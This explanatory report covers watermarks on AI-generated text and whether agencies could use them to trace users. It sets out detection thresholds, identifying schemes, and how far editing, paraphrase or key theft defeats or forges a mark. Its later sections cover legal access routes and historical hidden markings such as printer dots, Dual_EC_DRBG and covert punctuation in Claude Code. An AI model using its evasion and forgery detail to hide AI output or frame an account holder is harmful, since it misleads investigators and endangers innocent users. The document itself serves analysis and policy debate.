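The strength of the mark matters even more. At the detection rates reported for OpenAI's watermark, a text would need roughly 1,000 to 1,250 tokens to reach 7.0. The zero-bit version of WeaveMark detected about 98% of marked texts at 50 tokens, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that strength, about 130 tokens might be enough. Park and colleagues' test texts evidently carried far more signal per word than OpenAI's do, so the length needed could differ several-fold between providers.

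The bell curve also gives poor estimates of how often very rare scores occur. Fernandez and colleagues ran detectors with ten different keys on 100,000 Wikipedia texts and found many more false positives than the usual formula predicted. One article about a genus of insects repeated the same few tokens so often that the formula put the odds of its score at about one in 10²¹. Counting each repeated sequence only once and using exact probabilities largely fixed the problem. For Aaronson's scoring rule, the exact threshold at one in a trillion is about 7.6 standard deviations, which raises the number of tokens needed from 620 to about 730. But a million tests can check error rates only down to about one in a million, so a claimed rate of one in a trillion would still depend on theory.

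The threshold also has to be stricter when more documents are searched. An agency that searched a million unmarked texts at a rate of one false match per 830 texts would get about 1,200 false matches. A false-match rate of one in 10¹⁸ per key would almost eliminate them, but would require about 960 tokens of text instead of 620.

Identifying the user is easier with images because they have more room for a message than text does. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, gave each simulated user a 64-bit mark and attributed an image to the user whose mark matched best, provided at least 90% of the bits agreed. With 100,000 users and unedited images, they attributed more than 94% of images correctly even for the user with the worst results. Average accuracy stayed close to 100% with a million users. They calculated that it would remain very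 high with 100 million, but did not test this.

### The computing cost

Goedecke's point about computing is stronger for routine scanning than for a single investigation. Testing a 620-token text against 1.2 billion keys means computing about 740 billion pseudorandom numbers. At an assumed speed of 10 million a second, one processor core would take about 21 hours. Each key can be tested separately, so a thousand cores could finish in a little over a minute. Janas and colleagues cite an existing method that takes about eight hours to try every 32-bit identity on one short text, but that work could be divided in the same way. A provider could do this for one important document, but a million documents would take about 21 million core-hours.

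A provider can avoid most of this work by organising the keys differently. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, agree that checking a separate key for every user would be too slow for widespread detection. They propose two keys for each bit of the account number, one for 0 and one for 1, so 31-bit account numbers need 62 keys in total. The provider marks different parts of a user's text with the keys that match the bits of that user's number, and the detector checks which key of each pair is present. The work then grows with the number of bits in the account number rather than the number of accounts.

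The scheme by Cohen and colleagues saves computing but needs more text. It treats text as a series of blocks, each long enough to carry a detectable zero-bit mark, and the number of blocks needed grows with the length of the embedded message. Even at one block per bit and 200 tokens per block, a 31-bit account number would take more than 6,000 tokens. The scheme does offer mathematical guarantees that most others lack. It works even when a user sends many prompts and adapts each one to the previous answers, and a passage too short to trace can still be detected as AI-generated.

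The scheme can also trace text when users combine their outputs to confuse the detector. It borrows a technique for tracing leaked films, in which a studio gives each reviewer a copy with slightly different scenes. If reviewers splice their copies together, the result still contains enough of a pattern to identify at least one of them. Cohen and colleagues prove that their version will identify at least one member of a colluding group and no innocent user, except with negligible probability. But the provider has to choose the maximum group size the scheme should withstand, and doubling that size more than quadruples the amount of text required. The University of Chicago, where the three worked, described the research as theoretical and said they had not implemented the watermark.

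Providers can more simply combine an ordinary mark with an identifying one by using a shared key for some words and the user's key for the rest, as Fu and Russell did. With 1,000 user keys, this cut false detections from 23.1% to 10.9%, but the share of texts for which the system got everything right, including the user, fell from 75.4% to 71.5%. The design would also suit covert use, because a public detector could check only the words marked with the shared key and report whether the text is watermarked, while the provider used the other words to find the account.

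### Editing, shortlists and repeated posts

Editing weakens a watermark that identifies the user more than it weakens a simple one, because the investigator already needs more evidence. If a scheme scores runs of five tokens, changing 10% of the words at random leaves about 59% of the runs intact. The detector then needs about 1,800 tokens instead of 620, nearly three times as much text. If someone changes a quarter of the words, it needs about 11,000 tokens.

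Tests on encoded messages show a similar weakness. Park and colleagues recovered 16-bit messages from 86.0% of 200-token texts after replacing 10% of the tokens with synonyms, but from only 44.2% after replacing 20%. Gloaguen and colleagues tested 32-bit messages and found that changing 10% of the words reduced recovery of the full message to almost zero for every scheme they tested. Their messages were twice as long, and they used a chat-tuned model with less random settings, which leaves less room for a signal. When another model paraphrased the text, recovery of each bit was little better than chance.

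But an investigator rarely has to consider every user. Jiang and colleagues point out that a provider can narrow the search by excluding accounts it trusts or using evidence such as internet addresses. If a document leaks from an office with 1,000 employees, and the agency knows which accounts they use, it needs about 280 tokens instead of 620. A provider with complete account logs might search those instead, but only if it still has the original output.

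A watermark that identifies the user could expose people who use AI to protect themselves. Fu and Russell give the example of someone who asks a language model to rephrase a text to conceal who wrote it. The new wording hides the author's style but carries a mark that leads back to the user's account. The mark is likely to be strong because the model has chosen most of the words.

A detector can also combine several texts from the same source. Jiang and colleagues raised their average accuracy on images from 99.8% to 100.0% by attributing several separately and taking a majority vote. With text, a detector can add up the evidence from different passages, so four posts of 155 tokens provide about as much as one of 620. A pseudonymous blogger who publishes 1,000 AI-generated tokens a week would reach 11,000 in less than three months. If the blogger kept using the same account and the provider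 did not change its key, changing a quarter of the words might protect a single post but not the whole blog.

### Matches that point to the wrong person

In the schemes described here, anyone with the key needed to read a mark can also insert it. An agency that obtained the key for an account could therefore use it with an openly available model to produce text that appeared to come from that account. A dishonest employee of the provider could do the same. The SAEMark paper states that it does not claim to prevent forgery by someone who knows the keys.

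Forging another user's mark without the key is harder. Jiang and colleagues report that one attack works against several image watermarks, including Tree-Ring, that add much the same pattern to every picture, but fails against several newer ones that adapt the pattern to the image. For text, Aremu and colleagues used a classifier to show that an outsider can sometimes learn to recognise an account's mark. They caution that recognising a mark, working out its rules and identifying its user are separate tasks, and their experiment did not test forgery.

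A false accusation can also happen without forgery. If Anna uses a chatbot to write an email to Ben, and Ben pastes three paragraphs of it into an anonymous post, the watermark in the post will point to Anna's account. The match is correct, because her account did generate the words. The same can happen when people share an account or a thief takes one over. A very low false-positive rate protects against chance matches but not against these cases.

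Anna would also have difficulty challenging the result because she could not rerun the test without her account's key, which the provider keeps secret. If the provider disclosed the key so that her own expert could check the match, anyone who obtained it could forge her mark, and the provider would have to give her account a new key.

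## What would a government agency gain, and could it get access in secret?

AI providers usually store customers' conversations with their models, along with each customer's name, email address and payment details, and government agencies can demand these records. An agency that can get the original conversation may have little use for a watermark hidden in the answer, which is the best reason to doubt that covert watermarking would be worth the trouble. A watermark matters mainly when the records no longer exist or the agency would rather not ask for them.

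### What agencies can already get

*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported in October 2025 on a newly unsealed search warrant from Maine. Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, was trying to identify the administrator of several child abuse sites on the dark web. The administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and had shared some prompts and answers. The agency asked OpenAI which account they came from. The warrant also sought the user's other conversations, name, address and payment data, according to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025). OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet.

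This search went from a text to an account, as a search using an identifying watermark would. Lawyers call it a reverse search because the police start with the evidence and look for a suspect. Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, thought this warrant was narrow enough because long, distinctive answers pointed to a single account. A demand for everyone who had searched for a particular street address would be broader, since it might identify party guests and a pizza delivery driver as well as an arsonist.

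A log search needs much less text than a watermark. If a model has, on average, four equally likely choices for each word, the chance that it would give another user the same 20 words in answer to the same prompt is one in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Under the earlier assumptions, a watermark needs about 620 tokens to reach that level of confidence for each account. Stock phrases are less distinctive, but two unusual sentences would often be enough. The log also records the prompt, the time and any earlier drafts.

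Agencies are using this route more often. The table shows the requests that OpenAI has reported, excluding national security demands.

| Period | Account details only | Content of conversations | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose from 71 in OpenAI's report for late 2024 to 794 on its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same period, 2 for content and 20 for account details. These numbers are small for services of this size, although one request can cover several accounts.

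In the United States, police generally need a warrant to read the conversations themselves. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers are the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act, the federal law on data held by online services. The federal government seems to agree, since it obtained warrants for the ChatGPT account and for a known suspect's prompts to xAI's Grok.

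The law on broad reverse searches is less settled. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from another company. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable. The warrant asked for data on phones near a robbery, not on a named suspect. Courts will have to decide how far the ruling applies to chatbot prompts.

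Abdalla (2026) points out in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that, whatever the law allows, an agency can get only what the provider has kept in a form it can link to a user. Location warrants once made up more than a quarter of the US warrants Google received. Google then changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them. An AI provider could do something similar with conversations. But if it had also put account numbers in its watermark, the identifying information would remain in every text that users had published or sent, where the provider could not delete it.

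### A leaked memo

Suppose a newspaper publishes a leaked ministry memo that an official wrote with the ministry's own AI service. The ministry can probably search its records for the account that generated the memo. A watermark would lead to the same account, but the account's owner may have had nothing to do with the leak.

A watermark would be more useful if the leaker had reworded the memo with a private chatbot account before sending it. Investigators might then not know which company to approach. They could find out by running the text through several providers' detectors, even if the mark did not identify anyone, and then get a warrant for that company's logs.

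The ministry could also set a trap by having a model reword the memo for each recipient, using a different watermark key each time. The mark in a leaked copy would point to the person who received it. The ministry could do this in secret, without a provider's help, by using an openly available model. But it would need a list of who got which key, and a watermark would add little because the ministry could just as easily keep the different versions and compare them with the leaked one.

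### An anonymous political post

US agencies often identify anonymous critics by sending websites administrative subpoenas, which don't require a judge's approval. EFF, an American digital rights group, says US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent nearly 500 to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020. The Department of Homeland Security sent 21 to Reddit in the second half of 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics* describes demands for the names, addresses and banking details of people behind accounts that had criticised ICE.

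These subpoenas work on posts people write themselves and on posts too short for a watermark. They also give people a chance to object. According to EFF, ICE has had to withdraw some after users went to court or companies pushed back. An agency that held the keys and the list of accounts could identify an author without contacting anyone, so nobody would have a chance to challenge it. It could also link posts the author had published under different names, including on sites that keep no records.

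An identifying watermark might also make it legally easier to identify a user. US police need a warrant to search stored conversations for a passage. If they could read an account number from the watermark in a public post, they would need only the account holder's name, and OpenAI (2025) accepts a subpoena for such information. After *Chatrie*, a court might decide that reading the watermark is itself a search, but no court appears to have considered the question.

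### A foreign influence campaign

A campaign's prompts can reveal far more than its posts. An instruction to write fifty comments in the voices of different retired teachers is strong evidence of deception, even though each comment may look harmless on its own. Providers already look for such misuse. Anthropic publishes reports on malicious users and banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of violations.

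An identifying watermark could help connect posts on different platforms to a single account. It might also help an agency with no legal power over the provider, for example because the company and its logs are in a hostile country. But the account may be in a false name, and a campaign's organisers can avoid the watermark by running an open model on their own computers. The watermark would mostly identify careless campaigns, along with ordinary users, who have less reason to hide.

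### Text whose logs no longer exist

Watermarks have their clearest advantage when the provider has deleted the conversation. An account number encoded in a text would remain there years later, as long as nobody had edited the text too heavily. Under key binding, the provider would also have to keep the list that links keys to customers. If it had deleted the account details too, the agency would have a number or a key but no name, unless somebody had kept a copy of the list.

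US agencies can already ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they apply for a warrant or other order. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. These requests are useful only if the agency already suspects someone, whereas a watermark would still work for people who came under suspicion long after they wrote the text.

### Sorting speech without identifying anyone

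Even a watermark that is the same for every user would let an agency sort large amounts of text by whether a particular company's model helped write it.

For example, a government department might receive 100,000 public comments on a proposed rule, 20,000 of them written by a chatbot. If its detector caught 80% of marked comments and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, as OpenAI's does with 200-token passages, it would correctly flag 16,000 comments and wrongly flag 800. If the chatbot had written only 1,000 of the comments, the detector would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag 990, so most flags would be false alarms.

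The department could give flagged comments less weight without telling anyone. Even a correct flag would not show whose opinion a comment expressed. Anthropic warns that text can carry Claude's mark when someone has used Claude only to translate or proofread it. In a translation, the model chooses nearly every word, so the mark may be strong even though a person wrote the original. Secret screening would be especially unfair to people who write in their first language and use AI to translate.

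### Using the official detector

The easiest way for police to read a watermark is to use the provider's detector openly. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must give police free access, and Bontcheva and colleagues allow no limit on the number of requests. For now, companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts, who include police.

The public can find out that this access exists but can't see individual searches. Providers must delete the texts they check and may keep only limited traffic records for security, so a provider might know that a police force had made 50,000 requests without knowing what the police had checked. If a provider supplied its detector as software, which the Code also allows, the police might be able to run it on their own computers without the provider seeing any requests.

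The Code also requires any replacement detector to recognise previously marked content. If a company closes or otherwise stops offering a detector it developed, it must give the detector to the authorities that enforce the AI Act, under confidentiality safeguards. A government body could therefore obtain a working detector lawfully. None of these rules allows the police to make a provider add a mark or change what it encodes.

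### Voluntary help and contracts

A provider could also choose to give an agency its key. Whether US law would allow this probably depends on what the key reveals. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids online services from volunteering customer records to the government, with exceptions for emergencies and customer consent. A list of which customer has which key would probably count as a customer record. Users can sue companies that disclose their records improperly (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026).

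A single key for all users contains no information about any particular customer, so the Act probably would not stop a provider from giving it to the agency. But the agency could not require the provider to change the watermark.

An agency has more room to change a watermark through a contract. A department that buys an AI service can ask for a separate watermark key for its own staff, or for a mark that encodes each employee's staff number, and both sides can agree to keep the arrangement confidential. Employment and data protection law might still require the department to tell its staff. The department would need the provider's consent for a change that affected other customers, though a large government customer has some leverage.

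Providers can refuse government requests. According to Pfefferkorn, downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic stood up to the US Department of Defense over issues that included mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute is not known to have involved watermarks, but it suggests that a provider may gain customers by publicly refusing a request, a benefit it would not get if the request were secret.

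### Compulsion in the United States

Warrants under the Stored Communications Act cover data a company already has, and a court can add a gag order that forbids the company from telling the user. The Act gives police no general power to decide what companies store. Pfefferkorn quotes the Harvard law student Jackie O'Neil, who wrote that without such a power, agencies are "at the mercy of large private companies". If police cannot use the Act to make a provider keep its logs, they can hardly use it to make the provider put account numbers in its answers.

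Prosecutors might still demand an existing key. In 2013 the US government obtained secret orders requiring Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, to hand over the private keys that protected all its users' traffic, although the target was one user, widely understood to be the whistleblower Edward Snowden. Lavabit's owner closed the service. An appeals court later upheld a contempt ruling on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government had the right to demand the keys. An AI provider could argue that it should run the detector itself and give investigators only the result.

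It is also unclear whether an American court could order a company to build something new. In 2016 the FBI persuaded a judge to order Apple to write software that would weaken the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a general law from 1789. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order. An order to watermark the text from one suspect's account would raise a similar question, and one covering every user would be much harder to defend.

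A national security letter is a narrower demand that the FBI can issue without a judge. OpenAI describes it as a request for limited information about a user's identity. The FBI can forbid the recipient to disclose the letter if it certifies that disclosure could cause certain harms, such as endangering national security. The recipient can ask a court to review the ban. A letter cannot be used to make a provider redesign its watermark, but if an agency had already read an account number from a text, a letter might be enough to get the account holder's name without involving a judge at any stage.

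Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gave agencies wider powers to monitor foreigners abroad. A special court approved each surveillance programme for up to a year. The government could then direct communications companies to help collect foreign targets' messages without a separate court order for each person. The court could hold a company in contempt for disobeying an order to comply.

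Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service says that orders and directives already in force continue until they expire. Until then, companies must still help and remain protected from lawsuits. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported on 20 November that collection could continue until 17 March 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups opposed renewal without major reforms. If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a FISA court order for each target after 17 March.

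The law required companies to provide the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection, and to protect its secrecy. That wording might cover a watermark key if an agency needed it to collect a foreign target's communications. It less plausibly covers adding a new mark, which would label text in advance but would not itself collect anything. No published ruling appears to settle the point.

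### The UK's power to change a service

British law provides a more direct route. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a communications company to be able to assist with surveillance. A senior judge has to approve the notice, and the company must not reveal it without permission. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group challenging the system in court, describes these notices as secret orders that compel companies to change their services.

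The main known example concerns Apple. Its Advanced Data Protection feature stores encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read what they keep in its iCloud storage service. In February 2025, after newspapers reported that the British government had sent it a secret notice, Apple withdrew the feature from British users. The government refused to say whether it had issued a notice. It also argued that Apple's legal challenge should remain secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected that argument in April 2025.

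Apple's first case ended after what the judges called a change of circumstances, and the company brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) ruled on whether the notice itself should remain secret. The ruling confirmed that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

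The secrecy also limited what Apple could say in the United States. According to a letter from two US lawmakers, quoted by Carmichael and colleagues, Apple asked the British government for permission to discuss the matter with American officials. The government let Apple brief the vice-president, the attorney general and their staff, but barred it from giving Congress further details. An American AI provider could face a similar restriction.

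According to Computer Weekly, Apple's first notice concerned targeted access and did not allow bulk surveillance of iCloud. But even targeted access may require a company to change its service for everyone so that agencies can later obtain one person's data. Similarly, a provider using an identifying watermark would mark every user's text, and an agency would seek authority to look up a particular author.

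It is uncertain whether a notice could require this. The Act defines communications services broadly enough that a chatbot may well qualify. But the government would also have to show that the mark was a necessary and proportionate way to help with surveillance that the Act permits. In the Apple case, the government told Martin that the notice only required the company to maintain its existing ability to help. A new mark in every answer would go further. Even so, a technical capability notice is the clearest power described here for making a provider change a service in secret.

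### Limits in the European Union

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not require an intelligence agency to watermark the output of its private model or to explain any mark it adds. The exclusion does not cover a public chatbot merely because an agency is interested in its output, and it does not give an agency any right to a provider's keys.

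EU data protection law is a stronger obstacle to watermarks that identify users. A watermark is personal data if the provider can link it to a person, so the provider needs a legal basis for using it and normally has to tell users what it is for. The provider could not lawfully collect identities in secret just because an agency had asked informally. Police who analyse the results have to follow a separate set of EU data protection rules.

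National laws can restrict these rights to protect security or investigate crime, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company remains subject to EU law when a government orders it to hand over data for national security. The court also ruled against the general and indiscriminate transfer of traffic and location data to security agencies. The case concerned electronic communications services and may not apply directly to chatbots. However, a secret identifying mark on everyone's text would raise similar objections.

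An EU country would therefore need a specific national law to force a provider to add such a mark, and the courts could strike that law down. Existing records are easier to obtain. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, which handles government requests under Irish law.

### China's open system of tracing

China's rules make AI output traceable without much need for a secret watermark. Since September 2025, providers have had to include their name or code and a reference number for the content in the metadata of generated files. The rules encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them. If a user asks for content without the visible label that is normally required, the provider must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

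Other Chinese laws require online services to keep network logs for at least six months and providers of synthetic media to verify their users' real identities. An investigator who finds the reference number in a file can therefore ask the provider for the matching record. The metadata disappears when someone copies a passage out of the file, so an identifying text watermark would still give investigators a way to trace copied text.

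China's National Intelligence Law also requires organisations to support intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. It is worded broadly enough that an agency could plausibly use it to demand a key or a new mark. A provider would have little chance of challenging such a demand in an independent court. The demand could also affect users outside China who use the same service.

### Stealing the key

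An agency that cannot compel a provider might break into its systems. Documents leaked by Snowden described how British and American agencies had broken into Gemalto, a Dutch maker of SIM cards, around 2010 to steal the encryption keys of mobile phones. Gemalto later accepted that it had probably been attacked but disputed that the attack led to a massive theft of keys.

Domestic law may authorise an intelligence agency to hack a foreign company even though the hacking is a crime where the company is based. The UK, for example, has warrants for hacking, which it calls equipment interference. An agency that steals a watermark key needs no gag order, because the provider may not know about the theft. If each customer had a separate key, the agency would also need to steal the list of accounts, and if it could do that, it might well be able to steal the logs too.

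Copying a key does not change the mark. To add account numbers to it, an intruder would have to alter the software that chooses the words and hide the change from the company's engineers, which is much riskier than copying a key once. A provider can also limit the damage from a stolen key by changing its keys regularly, since an old key can't be used to read text marked with a new one.

### Has any agency done this?

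There appears to be no public evidence that a government agency has covertly used AI-output watermarks to trace or watch people. No known case shows an agency secretly obtaining a provider's watermark key or ordering a provider to add an identifying mark. In the ChatGPT and Grok cases, investigators asked for stored data. Dudley-Nicholson's *Future AI chatbots may secretly dob on their users* describes only Google's research on detecting AI writing, despite what its headline suggests.

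Such a case has had little time to emerge, because Gemini was the only major chatbot known to watermark its text until August 2026. Secrecy could also hide a case for years. The ChatGPT warrant was under seal until shortly before Forbes reported it, and for almost two years the British government refused to confirm a notice that newspapers around the world had already described.

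## What do past cases of hidden marking show?

Companies and governments have put hidden signals comparable to AI watermarks in other products. Colour printers and copiers printed tiny tracking dots on pages for about twenty years before most owners could have heard of them. In June 2026, developers found hidden marks in the requests that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sent to the company.

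Crypto AG's cipher machines and the random-number standard Dual_EC_DRBG contained secret weaknesses rather than marks. They are comparable to a keyed watermark because they worked normally for their users while giving an advantage to people who knew the secret.

### Yellow dots on colour prints

Many colour laser printers add yellow dots, each less than a millimetre across, to every page. The dots are hard to see on white paper but look black under blue light. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains the code in Xerox's DocuColor printers, which repeat a 15-column, 8-row grid of dots all over the page.

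Seven of the rows stand for the values 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the values of the dots in a column are added to give a number. Dots at 64 and 1, for example, make 65. The printer writes its serial number two digits at a time, so 00654321 takes four columns with the values 00, 65, 43 and 21. Other columns give the date and time. The printer adds a dot in the top row whenever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so a reader who misses one can tell there is an error. There is no secret key, so anyone who knows the layout can read the code.

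PC World magazine drew attention to the practice in November 2004. A Xerox researcher told the magazine that the company had developed the technique about twenty years earlier to calm fears that people would use its copiers to forge banknotes. According to EFF, manufacturers created the codes at the request of the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. Xerox admitted that it provided the dots to the government but indicated that only the Secret Service could read them.

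EFF showed in October 2005 that this was wrong. It asked supporters to send in test pages, and its researchers compared the dots to see which parts of the pattern changed. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* announced a simple way to read the date, time and serial number. The researchers needed about a week, less than $1,000 and a $60 children's microscope, according to Cheung's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*.

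The Secret Service said it used the information only to investigate counterfeiting, but EFF pointed out that no law limited it to that use. No law required the dots either, and an analysis quoted by Schneier in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* noted that manufacturers were free to stop adding them or to let customers opt out. Only some manufacturers mentioned the tracking information in their documentation, and none explained exactly how it worked.

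The extent of the arrangement is still unclear. EFF sent freedom of information requests to ten federal agencies. *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*, by Dave_Minsky, reports that the Secret Service released the names of companies that had cooperated in 2012. In a 2015 note in its *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, EFF wrote that some of the released documents suggested that all the major manufacturers had secretly agreed with governments to make their prints traceable, but that it did not know whether this was correct. EFF offered to publish a denial from any manufacturer.

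In June 2017, The Intercept published a scan of a secret National Security Agency (NSA) report on Russian attempts to hack US election systems. The scan showed the tracking dots of a Xerox DocuColor printer, and Seth Schoen of EFF explained that they revealed where and when someone had printed the document. The FBI had already arrested Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, for leaking it.

According to the FBI's affidavit, creases in the copy that reporters had shown to the government suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building. NSA records showed that six people had printed it, and only Winner's work computer had been in email contact with the news outlet. The affidavit does not mention the dots, which are often assumed to have given Winner away. Investigators may also have read them, which could have confirmed the printer and the time of printing. On the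 published evidence, access records were enough to find the leaker, just as a chatbot provider's logs often would be.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it through a foundation in Liechtenstein. This let them sell other governments machines whose messages American and German analysts could read.

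Crypto AG's electronic machines combined each message with a long stream of characters that was supposed to look random. The receiving machine produced the same stream from a shared key and used it to recover the message. NSA cryptographers designed versions in which the stream seemed endless but repeated itself often enough for their computers to work out the pattern. The machines still encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so customers had no obvious reason to complain. The company sold secure versions to some friendly countries and weakened versions to others.

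Only a few people at the company knew who owned it. Some of its engineers became suspicious because they understood the machines. One of them, Peter Frutiger, went to Damascus in the 1970s to deal with complaints from the Syrian government and apparently repaired the weakness without asking his superiors. The NSA noticed that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages, and the company's chief executive fired Frutiger in 1977.

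The affair became much more public after Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. The company paid $1 million for his release and then dismissed him. Bühler, who had not known about the scheme, took his suspicions to journalists. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had rigged the machines, which Crypto AG denied. Several governments suspended or cancelled their contracts, but Iran soon started buying again.

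Proof of the ownership came only in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published an investigation based on internal CIA and BND histories. The BND had sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA had remained an owner until 2018. Crypto International, a Swiss company that had bought part of the business, said it had no connection to either agency. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known about the weakened machines since 1993.

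### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys, and anyone who can predict those numbers can often read the encrypted data. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together to give other points on it. Adding s copies of a point P together gives a point called sP. Computing sP is easy, but finding s from P and sP is practically impossible. The standard fixed two points, P and Q, without showing how Q was chosen.

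The generator keeps a secret number s. To produce output, it calculates the point sQ and releases all but 16 bits of its horizontal coordinate. It then calculates the point sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next s.

Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, one of which gives sQ. Multiplying that by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which contains the generator's next secret number. They can use the following output to check which possibility was right, and then predict everything the generator produces. Such a d certainly exists, and although nobody can feasibly calculate it from P and Q, the person who chose the points could have picked d first.

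Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, explained this possibility at a conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of deliberately building in a back door. Their argument used only the published formula, so it could show that a back door was possible but not whether anyone knew d. The security company RSA kept Dual_EC_DRBG as the default in one of its toolkits for software developers.

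In September 2013, the New York Times reported that NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST promptly advised against using the method and later dropped it from the standard. That December, Reuters reported that RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made the method its default. RSA denied that it had knowingly agreed to weaken its products. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 warning was "regrettable", but he did not say that the NSA had held d.

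Another group seems to have exploited the same design. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own choice of Q. In December 2015 it disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls. Outside researchers then worked out that someone had replaced Q in 2012, presumably with a point whose matching d they knew. An intruder could therefore take over a hidden access route by changing one constant.

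### Hidden punctuation in Claude Code

Claude Code runs on a developer's computer and sends requests to a Claude model. It adds background information to what the developer has typed, including a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Thereallo, a pseudonymous developer who was inspecting the program for privacy reasons, described a function in version 2.1.196 that could change the punctuation of that line to carry a hidden message (*Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*).

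The function did nothing for people who connected directly to Anthropic. It ran only if the user had set the program to send its requests through another server, as companies with an internal gateway do, and as customers of unauthorised resellers do. It then made three checks:

- If the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.
- It looked for the server's name in a list of Chinese companies, AI laboratories and resellers. One entry was just "cn", which covered every address under China's national domain.
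- It searched the server's name for 11 keywords linked to Chinese AI services, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu".

The last two results determined which of four similar-looking characters appeared as the apostrophe in "Today's". The table shows what the code would have done for five users.

| Server the user connected through | Time zone | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company gateway, not on the list | Berlin | Ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) | 2026-06-30 |
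| Company gateway, not on the list | Shanghai | Ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) | 2026/06/30 |
| Reseller on the list | Berlin | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) | 2026-06-30 |
| Unlisted server with "deepseek" in its name | Shanghai | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) | 2026/06/30 |
| Server on Moonshot's own domain | Shanghai | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) | 2026/06/30 |

Two date formats and four apostrophes give eight combinations, or 3 bits of information. That is enough to sort users into groups but not to identify an individual user. But the same block of background information could include the user's email address in plain text.

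Anthropic has not explained why it put the signal in the prompt. One likely reason is that a reseller's server hides the customer's internet address but has to pass on the prompt, so a mark there would probably get through. The program also disguised its lists by storing them in a scrambled form that a simple calculation reversed, so a text search of the program for "deepseek" would not have found the keyword.

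Two people found the marks independently. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026) reports that the Reddit user LegitMichel777 came across them on 30 June while searching the program for a way to restore a disabled feature. Thereallo published the same findings that day. The security researcher Adnane Khan then confirmed them in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*.

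The marks had been in Claude Code for about three months. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* traces them to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, whose release notes did not mention them. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote on X that they were "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. He did not explain why he gave March as the launch date when the version was released in April.

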